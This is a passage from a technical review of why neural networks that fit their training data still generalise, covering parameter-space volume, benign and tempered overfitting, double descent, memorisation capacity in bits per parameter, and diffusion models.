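Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so it is close to a matrix of rank one. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, the probability that Guess and Check finds a network that generalises badly falls like 1/L as the depth L grows. The proof covers only networks with no activation function and with weights rescaled to keep the product at a fixed size. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices of rank one, Alexander and colleagues saw both effects, including with a variant of ReLU that their theorems do not cover.

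The depth result holds because the target has the structure that deep random products favour. The same argument suggests that Guess and Check would struggle to find a full-rank target in a deep model, because very few weight settings come near one. The width theorem fixes the tolerance for the training fit in advance, and a tolerance that shrinks as the width grows might change the outcome.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

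Guess and Check is infeasible for large networks, but researchers can estimate the size of the region around a trained network's weights where its predictions stay nearly the same. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) move away from the trained weights in random directions and measure how far they can go before the predictions change noticeably. They use these distances to estimate the probability that random starting weights would fall in that region.

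For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimate was one in 10^(360,000,000). This probably understates the volume, because most of it lies along a few rare directions in which the region extends very far, and random sampling tends to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by using statistics from the Adam optimiser to choose flatter directions, but they do not know how close the result is to the true volume.

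They also compared two image networks with 3.4 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally, and the other with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss, but the second generalised worse and ended up in a smaller region. This fits the volume hypothesis, though the second network's region was the larger one for much of training, and the order reversed only after about 30,000 steps.

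Volumes alone do not explain which parameter settings training reaches, since training might be biased towards small regions. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample parameter settings exactly in proportion to volume, adjusted for loss. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending up in a given low-loss basin is proportional to its volume.

A training method can favour some interpolating networks heavily without raising the error bound much. Suppose it reaches any set of interpolating networks at most K times as often as random sampling would. The probability of a bad network then rises by at most a factor of K, which adds (log K)/N to the error bound. With K = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and N = 100,000, this adds 0.7 percentage points. However, none of these experiments measures K for gradient descent.

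### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Yang, Zhang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion than Peleg and Hein in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026). They estimated volumes with methods from molecular simulation and used much larger training sets. In many of their tests, typical networks with low training loss did at least as well as networks trained by carefully tuned gradient descent.

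Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set explained the difference. They studied networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, on ten-class problems with 30, 300 or 600 training images. Drawing networks at random until one fit the training set would be hopeless, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It moves between networks by flipping a few weights at a time, with a growing penalty for returning to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. They estimated how many networks have each combination from the penalty needed to even out the visits. The longest run took 645 hours.

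The table gives test accuracy for their basic architecture. "Random" is the most common accuracy among interpolating networks. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
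| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The gap between random networks and gradient descent on MNIST shrank from 30 points to 13.5 as the training set grew. Most of the other comparisons showed the same trend, although for the deeper architecture on MNIST the gap widened again between 300 and 600 images. The range of test accuracies among interpolating networks also narrowed with more data. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent dominates when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate.

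That reconciliation is plausible, but it looks weaker when errors are compared as ratios rather than in percentage points. On MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as networks trained by gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent normally takes small continuous steps, so training networks with weights of 1 and −1 requires a workaround, which may have worsened its results. The effect of width also varied between experiments. Random fits were better in wider networks here, but width made almost no difference for Peleg and Hein and made results worse in the matrix problem.

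### Does simplicity explain it?

Many researchers sum up the explanation as a form of Occam's razor: random parameters tend to produce simple functions, and simple functions generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the second claim because they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single function to generalisation. The classical guarantee for a small class of functions holds even if every function in it is complicated. The length of a function's description also depends on the language used to describe it.

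The argument about volumes provides a partial reply. Let p(h) be the fraction of parameter space that computes the function h, and call h simple if p(h) is large. Once someone has chosen the architecture and the distribution of weights, this measure leaves no further choice of language. With weights of finite precision there are finitely many functions, and their fractions add up to 1. Give each function its own limit:

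t(h) = (log(1/p(h)) + log(1/δ)) / N.

A function h whose true risk exceeds t(h) fits all N examples with probability at most e^(−N·t(h)), which equals δ·p(h). These probabilities add up to at most δ over all functions. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function h that fits the training set has a true risk of at most t(h).

This theorem concerns a property of a single function. It applies to a fit found by any method, including gradient descent, and to any source of independent examples. Bounds of this type date back to the 1980s. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss some closely related bounds and argue that such bounds are tight only when the data suit the chosen distribution, which is an assumption about the learning problem.

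The proof does not depend on simplicity in the ordinary sense. It works for any distribution over functions chosen before seeing the data, even one that heavily favours bizarre functions. The guarantee also needs no assumption about the true function. If a function with a large p(h) fits the data, it will probably predict well. We need an assumption about the true function to explain why such a function would fit real data at all.

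Checking that p(h) is large enough is difficult in practice. Scherlis and Belrose estimate it at around one in 10^(1,000,000) for the CIFAR-10 networks. Taken at face value, this gives a limit of about 46 for 50,000 images, far above the useful range. The true volume may be much larger, because the method underestimates it and because distant regions of parameter space can compute the same function.

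The random-interpolator bound explicitly requires the true function to have a large p, but most functions have a small one. Because the values of p add up to 1 across all functions, at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions can have a p of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or more. A million possible inputs allow 2^(1,000,000) two-class labellings, so an architecture can favour only a tiny fraction of them. Random labels almost always fall outside that fraction. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard volume as a consequence of the architecture's bias towards simple functions, and argue that it cannot be a basic explanation by itself. Whether a region of parameter space generalises well depends on the function to be learned.

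It is an empirical question why the functions behind photographs or text should be among the favoured few. The 16-image experiments suggest that the match is good for handwritten digits. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the idea that the world is simple, but find it too sweeping to explain much. They give more weight to the possibility that people help create the match by how they select, sort and label data. If so, it may hold for some kinds of data but not others.

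## How much harm does fitting wrong labels do?

Fitting wrong labels can do no harm or ruin predictions entirely, depending on how much each one changes predictions at other inputs. As the training set grows, the error of image networks that fit every label usually settles above the best possible level but well below that of random guessing. Most proofs that the harm disappears assume that the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples. When some kinds of input are rare, fitting unusual labels can improve predictions.

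### Nearest neighbours and three kinds of overfitting

Nearest-neighbour prediction gives a new input the label of the closest training input. It interpolates any training set with distinct inputs, because the training input closest to xᵢ is xᵢ itself.

Suppose there are two classes, the true class is constant around a new input, and someone flips 10% of all labels at random. The prediction is then wrong 10% of the time, and so is the new input's own label. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability

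0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

The best possible error on these noisy labels is 10%. More data bring the nearest neighbour closer, but the prediction still depends on a single label, so the error stays at 18%. A majority vote among the three nearest neighbours lowers the error to about 12%, but no longer fits the training set exactly, because two neighbours can outvote a training example's own label.

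Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort methods by the error they approach as the training set grows:

| Overfitting | Squared error in regression | Error rate with K equally common classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Best possible | Best possible |
| Tempered | Higher, but finite | Between the best possible and 1 − 1/K |
| Catastrophic | Grows without limit | 1 − 1/K, the same as random guessing |

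Nearest-neighbour prediction is tempered, and so is joining neighbouring points with straight lines in one dimension. If the true function is zero and the targets have noise of variance σ², the straight-line prediction a fraction u of the way between two neighbouring training inputs has variance ((1 − u)² + u²)σ². This averages 2σ²/3 over the gap, however close together the inputs are. A single polynomial of degree N − 1 through all N points is catastrophic.

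Mallinar and colleagues found tempered overfitting in neural networks too. They trained a large image network on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) with varying shares of flipped labels. When the network fitted all the labels, its error on clean test labels rose with the share flipped, and more data did not remove the increase. Across their classification experiments, each extra percentage point of flipped labels eventually added about one point of clean test error, which is also the rate for nearest neighbours. Networks came close to the best possible error when training was stopped before they fitted the wrong labels. The datasets were all of moderate size, so the experiments do not show what happens at much larger scale.

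A perfect fit has zero training error whether it is harmless or harmful. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) proved that every interpolating method stores the same amount of information about the label noise. Methods differ in how much their predictions on new inputs depend on which training sample they received. Nikolaou measures this dependence by the entropy of the prediction, which is zero bits if every sample leads to the same prediction and one bit if two classes are equally likely.

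The table shows a two-class task with 4,096 examples, one informative feature and 16 irrelevant ones. The best possible error is 15%, and every method has a training error of about 0.1%.

| Method | Entropy of prediction (bits) | Error above the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table plus smoothing | 0.007 | 0.1 points |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.045 | 0.5 points |
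| Gradient boosting (trees that correct earlier trees) | 0.406 | 6.4 points |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 12.5 points |
| Single decision tree | 0.660 | 13.1 points |

The top method returns the stored label for a training input and otherwise takes a majority vote among training examples with the same informative feature. Like the spike construction, it limits the effect of each wrong label to the input where it occurred.

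### How linear regression hides noise

In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm interpolator, which can confine noise in a similar way without a lookup table. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and each input has one strong coordinate with variance 1 and 100,000 weak coordinates with variance 0.0001 each. The strong coordinate determines the target, apart from noise.

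To fit the noise in an example, the interpolator adds a small multiple of that example's weak coordinates to the weights. As in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, the products of these added weights and the input's weak coordinates add up at the same input, to about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10, but mostly cancel at a new input, leaving about 0.03. The noise from all 1,000 examples adds only about 1,000/100,000 = 1% of σ² to the squared error on new inputs.

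The weak coordinates also absorb a little of the true signal. They multiply the strong coordinate's weight by about 1,000/(1,000 + 10), which reduces it by about 1%. If their total variance were 1,000 instead of 10, they would halve the weight. Fitting wrong labels is therefore harmless only if there are many weak coordinates and their total variance is small.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, made this precise. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, the perpendicular directions in which they vary independently or at least without correlation. Two effective ranks describe the directions left after removing the k strongest:

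rₖ = (Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ) / λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ².

If M equally weak directions remain, both equal M. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bN, where b is a fixed constant. The noise then adds an error of order

σ² (k*/N + N/R_{k*}),

as long as k* is below a certain fraction of N. Above that fraction, the extra error is at least a constant multiple of σ². Overfitting is benign if r₀/N, k*/N and N/R_{k*} all tend to zero. The condition on r₀ protects the signal, and the other two keep the noise harmless.

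Data with one strong direction of variance 1 and N² weak directions of variance N^(−3/2) meet these conditions. Here r₀ = 1 + √N, k* = 1 and R₁ = N². With 10,000 examples the three ratios are about 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.0001, and they fall further as N grows.

The variances λᵢ = 1/i² do not meet these conditions. The variances after the k-th add up to about 1/k, and the largest of them is about 1/k², so rₖ is about k. This makes k* proportional to N, so the harm from the noise persists as N grows. With infinitely many directions and fixed variances, benign overfitting requires the variances to decay at a very particular rate, such as 1/(i log²(i + 1)). Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than N.

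Kernel regression is linear regression on a fixed, often infinite, list of features of the input, and very wide networks in the near-linear regime behave like it. Mallinar and colleagues calculated that if the variance of the i-th feature falls like i^(−α), with α > 1, the squared error on noisy targets tends to ασ², so the overfitting is tempered. For the kernel of a very wide ReLU network, with inputs on a sphere, α is about 1 + 1/d. Fitting the noise therefore adds only about σ²/d to the error, or 2.5% of σ² in 40 dimensions. The Gaussian kernel's variances fall faster than any power, so its overfitting is catastrophic.

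Their calculation uses approximations from statistical physics. In one dimension, the fit from the Laplace kernel, which also has α = 2, approaches joining the dots. The calculation above gives a total error of 5σ²/3 for that fit, while the formula gives 2σ². So the formula seems more reliable for predicting the kind of overfitting than its exact size.

### Solutions that minimise other norms

As noted earlier, sign descent can reach the interpolator with the smallest maximum weight instead of the smallest sum of squares. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, proved that this solution can also overfit benignly. For M weak coordinates of variance s² and a few strong ones, their conditions, up to logarithmic factors, are

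- s²M ≪ N ≪ M for the smallest sum of squares;
- s²M² ≪ N ≪ M for the smallest maximum weight.

With 1,000 examples and 100,000 weak coordinates, the condition for the sum of squares requires s² to be well below 0.01, and the condition for the maximum weight requires it to be well below 0.0000001. The worked example above has s² = 0.0001, so it meets only the first condition. The second is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so sign descent might still do well in that example.

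Minimising the sum of absolute weights is less safe. Earlier work proved benign overfitting for this norm with Gaussian inputs, but Barzilai and Shamir showed that the extra error can grow at least like σ² log N if each input coordinate is plus or minus a fixed value.

In *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026) cover the norms between these extremes under several weaker assumptions about the inputs. They also describe an earlier result for a target with one nonzero weight and N² Gaussian inputs. Minimising the sum of absolute weights favours such sparse solutions, but the error falls only like σ²/log N. Minimising a norm that favours sparsity slightly less reduces the error to about σ²/N, because it spreads the noise over more weights.

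### Double descent

In the textbook account, test error first falls as a model gains parameters and then rises as it starts to fit noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) extended this curve past the interpolation threshold, the point where the model can fit every training example. Test error peaked near the threshold and then fell again, a pattern the paper named double descent.

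One of their experiments used 10,000 MNIST digits and a network with fixed random hidden units, so that only the output weights were trained. With 10,000 hidden units, the network could only just fit the data, and it classified new digits no better than guessing. With many more units, its error on new digits fell below the lowest level reached before this peak. In a fully connected network trained on 4,000 digits with ten outputs, the threshold for fitting the training data was about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units.

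Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the true weights are all zero, so that every error comes from fitting noise, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances. Write γ = P/N. For large N, the extra squared error is

- σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1, a formula that *When predict can also explain* takes from earlier theory;
- σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1, for the minimum-norm interpolator.

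| Parameters, with 1,000 examples | Extra error, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 1 |
| 900 | 9 |
| 990 | 99 |
| 1,010 | 100 |
| 1,100 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

Near the threshold, there is little freedom in choosing weights that fit the training set exactly, and some of them may have to be huge. For example, if the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have targets 0 and 1, the only weights that fit are (0, 10). With a third feature, equal to 0 for the first input and 1 for the second, the minimum-norm weights are about (0, 0.1, 0.99), and their norm is roughly a tenth as large. Belkin and colleagues give the same explanation for the second descent in their experiments, which is that more features make smoother fits with smaller norms available.

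*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work on the peak from as early as 1989. Later experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues also found double descent in deep networks. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), it was strongest with added label noise and weaker when training stopped early. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) reports that the best amount of weight decay removes the second descent in linear regression.

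Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, objected that the horizontal axis combines different ways of adding parameters. In Belkin and colleagues' experiment with decision trees, the parameter count rises first because a single tree gains leaves and then, once that tree fits the data, because the method averages more trees. When Curth and colleagues varied leaves and trees separately, neither curve had a second descent. They could also move the peak by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

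In linear regression with more features than training examples (P > N), the minimum-norm solution depends on only N combinations of the features. Extra features improve those combinations without adding to their number. Curth and colleagues therefore measured the effective number of parameters, based on how strongly predictions at new inputs depend on the training targets. This number does not increase past the interpolation threshold, and test error plotted against it follows the traditional U-shaped curve.

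The argument doesn't change any measured error, so adding features past the threshold still helps. But it shows that the raw parameter count is a poor measure of complexity past that point. The analysis covers trees, boosting and linear regression, and doesn't settle the question for deep networks.

### ReLU networks that fit noisy data

The proofs for ReLU networks cover much narrower cases than the experiments. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied networks with one input and one hidden layer that fit noisy targets with the smallest sum of squared weights. They proved that, with high probability, overfitting is tempered in terms of absolute error but catastrophic in terms of squared error.

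Both can be true because squaring gives more weight to rare, tall peaks. A peak of height 1,000 over a thousandth of the inputs adds about 1 to the average absolute error but about 1,000 to the average squared error. The kind of overfitting a network has can therefore depend on the choice of loss.

The harm also depends on input dimension. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), Kornowski and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer when the true label is always the same and some training labels are flipped. Overfitting is tempered in one dimension and benign when the dimension is at least of order N² log N, where N is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples that is about 27 billion dimensions, ignoring constants, against 2,352 for the cropped CIFAR-10 images. The theorem doesn't cover the wide range between these extremes, which includes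 almost every real dataset.

In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024), Harel and colleagues proved tempered overfitting for two of the networks that fit the data, the smallest one and one chosen at random. The networks consist of threshold units with binary weights, so the result does not cover ReLU networks.

The earlier counting argument for random interpolating networks suggests why the harm is limited. Recording which 10% of N labels are wrong takes about 0.47N bits. If fitting the wrong labels mainly requires storing those bits, a fraction of at least about 2^(−0.47N) of all networks fit the data. A network with error rate t on noisy labels fits all N examples with probability (1 − t)ᴺ. Networks with that error rate can make up most of those that fit only if 1 − t is at least about 2^(−0.47) = 0.72, so t is at most about 28%. This bound is worse than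 the 18% for nearest neighbours but much better than guessing.

### Why smoothness can spread the damage

A preference for smooth functions makes predictions near the training inputs more reliable when the data is clean, but it can do lasting harm when the data is noisy. A smooth function changes slowly, so fitting a wrong label also pulls its predictions for nearby inputs towards that label.

Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, proved this for inputs of fixed dimension. A Sobolev norm measures the size of a function together with its derivatives up to some order k. Averages of their p-th powers determine the norm, and the theorem covers orders between d/p and 1.5d/p. Consider any interpolating function whose norm is at most c times the smallest possible. With high probability, its error exceeds the best possible by at least

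C · c^(−pd/(kp − d)),

where C does not depend on N.

The proof has three steps:

1. Placing a smooth bump at each training input gives an interpolating function, which limits how large the smallest norm can be.
2. Many training examples have badly wrong targets and are relatively far from all other examples.
3. A function with a nearly minimal norm must stay close to each of those wrong targets throughout a small ball around it.

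The balls shrink as the training set grows, but their number grows in proportion to N, so together they occupy a fixed share of the input space.

With d = 3, p = 2 and k = 2, the exponent is −6, so doubling the allowed norm divides the guaranteed harm by 64. The harm still doesn't vanish with more data. It can vanish only for functions whose norm grows ever further above the minimum, such as narrow spikes. This result doesn't contradict benign overfitting in linear regression, where the number of useful weak directions grows faster than N. The theorem applies to networks only if training nearly minimises a norm of this kind.

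### When the best predictor almost interpolates

Benign overfitting means that an exact fit does no lasting harm. Good prediction may even require fitting the data more closely than the noise level would suggest. In *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, Cheng and Barber (2026) showed that whether this happens in linear regression with at least as many weights as examples depends on what we know about the true weights before seeing the data.

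In the simplest case, each target is a separate unknown number plus noise. The unknown numbers come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance v, and the noise has variance σ². The best estimate multiplies the target by v/(v + σ²), which leaves an average squared training error of

σ⁴/(v + σ²).

If v = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the best predictor's training error is about 1% of the noise variance, so it nearly interpolates. If σ² = 10, the figure is 91%, and a close fit is harmful. For other distributions, Cheng and Barber replace v with two quantities. The first measures the overall spread of the true signal, and the second measures how sharply its distribution peaks. Fitting well below the noise level is necessary when the noise is small compared with the second quantity, and harmful when the noise is large compared with the first. Between these cases, the best training error can behave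 irregularly.

Knowing that most weights are close to zero makes the distribution sharply peaked, so there is almost no range where close fitting is necessary. Even in that range, an exact fit is slightly worse than the optimum when there is noise, because the best training error is then always above zero.

An exact fit can also hurt when every label is correct. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies linear regression with one informative direction among many irrelevant ones. As in the earlier example, the irrelevant directions make the minimum-norm interpolator shrink the informative weight. Correcting this shrinkage makes the predictions overshoot the training targets. In the paper's example, the informative direction has 100 times the variance of each of the 50,000 irrelevant ones. The interpolator needs 500 examples to reach a squared error of 0.25, while the best weighted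 sum of training inputs needs about 15.

### Rare cases and isolated facts

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the main obstacle to accurate prediction is often a shortage of examples of rare cases, not label noise. Many real datasets have a long tail of rare subtypes, such as unusual breeds or camera angles, some of which appear only once in the training set. A method memorises an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the example but probably would not have done so without it.

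Memorising rare examples can reduce error on new inputs even when some labels are wrong. Suppose 10,000 rare subtypes together make up 10% of a two-class problem, and each subtype's label can be learned only from its own examples. With 100,000 training examples, each subtype appears once on average, and about 37% appear exactly once. These single-example subtypes account for about 3.7% of new inputs. A method that ignores single examples has to guess their labels, which adds about 1.8 percentage points to its error. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, memorising the single examples instead adds about 0.4 points.

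The method cannot keep the useful labels and drop the wrong ones, because a mislabelled example and the only example of a rare subtype look statistically the same during training (*SoK*, 2023). Memorising both is worthwhile in this calculation unless half the labels are wrong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments on images and text support the theory, but that a high noise rate can cancel the benefit and it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model might also benefit by combining memorised rare features in new ways.

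Some labels are worth storing even if they never help with a new input. No rule predicts the capital of France, but a language model should still be able to give it. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study this in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. In their setup, a linear rule determines most of the training labels, and the rest, a fraction ε, are random "facts". The training data don't mark which labels are facts. They are indistinguishable from data labelled by the rule with a fraction ε/2 of the labels flipped, since half the random labels agree with the rule by chance.

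They score the result differently, using both the error on new inputs that follow the rule and the share of facts the model gets wrong when it sees them again. Some weight decay can improve performance on the rule but worsen recall of the facts. With kernel regression and squared loss, many kernels learn the rule as well as possible once the weight decay is tuned, but far fewer do so while recalling every fact.

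Farné and colleagues also tested a version of the task built from CIFAR-10 images. Fixed kernels showed the same trade-off. Deeper networks, which learn their own features, still recalled the facts and did better on the rule.

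## Do today's large models interpolate their training data?

Large language models generally do not interpolate their training data. Their main training run covers far more text than their parameters can store, usually in one or a few passes, so the loss stays well above zero. They come close to interpolating passages that recur often and small fine-tuning datasets. Image classifiers often do interpolate their training data. Image generators can fit their training images closely enough to copy them, but training normally stops long before they reach that point.

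### Predicting the next token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from those before it. Every position in a text is therefore a training example for a classifier. The input is the context (the preceding tokens), the target is the next token, and each token in the vocabulary is a class. Pretraining, the main training run, minimises cross-entropy, which is measured in bits per token when the logarithms are to base 2.

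This loss stays above zero when identical contexts have different continuations. Suppose four documents begin "The weather today is", and the next word is "sunny" in two of them, "cold" in one and "wet" in one. The best prediction gives these words probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, which leaves an average loss of 1.5 bits.

Long contexts are nearly all unique. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) cut web text into 64-token sequences and found that only 1–2% were duplicates. Conflicts, where the same context is followed by different tokens, therefore arise mainly in the first few tokens of a document. If they added 5 bits of loss at each of the first ten tokens of every 1,000-token document, the average loss could still fall to 0.05 bits per token.

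The transformer architecture of language models does not rule out a close fit either. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to fit one next token for each of N distinct sequences. As with ReLU networks, fitting arbitrary targets with that few parameters would require about √N bits per weight.

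Actual losses are much higher than conflicts alone would explain. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) extrapolates the losses of four open models on web text to very long contexts and gets 3.4 to 3.9 bits per token. One reason is that models often train on each passage only once. The open model Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens, just under one pass over its corpus, according to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026). In a single pass, the model predicts each passage before learning from it, so the recorded training loss estimates the loss on new text.

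### How many bits a parameter stores

Morris and colleagues trained models on random tokens to measure storage separately from knowledge of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no pattern to learn. If a trained model's total loss on a sequence is 100 bits, it has stored the other 604.

One study trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps each, adding sequences until the total information stored stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences. The average over all sizes was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9%. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since gradient descent may not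 find the parameter values that store the most.

Other estimates vary with the data and the length of training:

- *Physics of Language Models* (2024) had found 2 bits per parameter for invented facts.
- Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured 3.04 bits after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, using random tokens and a model with 2.2 million parameters.
- *Linger and Lose* (2026) reports 2.5 to 3.3 bits for invented facts about people.
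- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits in a test with random labels.
- Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 to 1 bit for random binary strings. They showed some strings far more often than others, so the rare ones had little chance to be stored.

Basareh and colleagues dispute that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too few settings. For datasets of 45 to 49,920 random facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could recall every fact. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

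However, this result leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token and grows with the number of people, places or things in the facts. At the largest size, the facts contained about 700,000 bits, and the model had 4,617 parameters outside the table. At 32 bits each, those could hold only 148,000 bits, so most of the information must have been in the table's roughly 316,000 parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted all parameters, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off, so their data support roughly proportional growth.

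### More text than storage

Suppose a model has 10¹¹ parameters that each store 3.6 bits, for a total of 3.6 × 10¹¹ bits. If its training text has 10¹³ tokens, each with 2 bits that no general knowledge could predict, the text contains 2 × 10¹³ unpredictable bits, about 55 times the model's capacity. Even if the model used all its storage for memorising, its training loss could fall at most 0.036 bits per token below the best possible loss on new text.

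Both inputs are uncertain. The figure of 3.6 bits per weight comes from models thousands of times smaller, and nobody knows exactly how unpredictable text is. But a 16-bit weight cannot hold more than 16 bits, and even at that limit the text would contain 12 times as much information as the weights could hold.

By the same figures, a model can store its training text only if the text has fewer than 1.8 tokens per parameter. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 tokens per parameter as the standard recommendation for making the best use of training compute. Developers often use far more, up to about 2,000, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which would be about 1,000 times more text than it could store.

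The largest open models can store more data. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, according to *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), so it could store the unpredictable part of about 1.8 trillion tokens. For comparison, *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes a corpus of 18 trillion tokens. This calculation is impossible for the leading closed models because their developers do not publish parameter counts.

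Morris and colleagues also tested memorisation on real text without duplicates. After training on very small datasets, the models could complete every 64-token training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the datasets grew, the success rate fell until it matched the rate on unseen text, so the remaining successes came from predictable text rather than memorisation.

### Where the fit is close

A model can store parts of its training corpus even if it cannot store all of it. By the same estimate, a novel of 100,000 tokens has about 200,000 unpredictable bits, less than a millionth of the storage in the example above. Nguyen and colleagues note that commercial language models can reproduce much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given the first few tokens of its first chapter.

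In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, models memorised the most frequent strings first, and larger models needed fewer repetitions. Earlier training also made later memorisation faster. When the researchers replaced all the strings with new random ones, accuracy fell to chance but recovered faster than it had risen at the start. The largest one-layer model then memorised some strings after seeing them once. A model trained for a single pass may therefore still have stored some of its data word for word.

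Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset, often with many passes over it. Tan and colleagues added 550,000 trainable weights to a frozen language model with half a billion parameters and trained those weights on random sequences. The new weights stored 98% of the information in 800 sequences after about 1,280 passes, but 54% of the information in 3,200 sequences after about 320 passes.

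How much a model memorises also depends on the type of fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues hid two-digit secrets in the answers of some training examples. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers, stored 92% of the secret bits. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers it generates itself, stored none, because the model rarely or never produced the secrets by chance.

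Image classifiers have much less to store, because they need to fit only the labels, not the images. ImageNet's 1.2 million labels, from 1,000 classes, contain at most 12 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 3.3 million parameters would be enough even if the labels were random. This estimate is rough, since the bits-per-parameter figure comes from transformers, but it is consistent with the near-perfect training accuracy that Zhang and colleagues saw in 2016.

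### Image generators

Most image generators are diffusion models. In training, the network receives images with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Its training loss cannot reach zero, because the same noisy image could have come from different originals. For squared loss and noise of standard deviation σ, the best guess for the original of a noisy image x is a weighted average of all the training images, with weights proportional to

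e^(−|x − xᵢ|²/(2σ²)).

Suppose the only training "images" are the numbers 0 and 1, and the noisy input is 0.3. At noise level σ = 1, the best guess of the clean image is 0.45. At σ = 0.1, it is almost exactly 0, the nearest training example. As the noise shrinks during generation, a network at the minimum of its training loss therefore moves towards a training image and produces a near-copy. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast this with classifiers, which can fit every label and still predict well.

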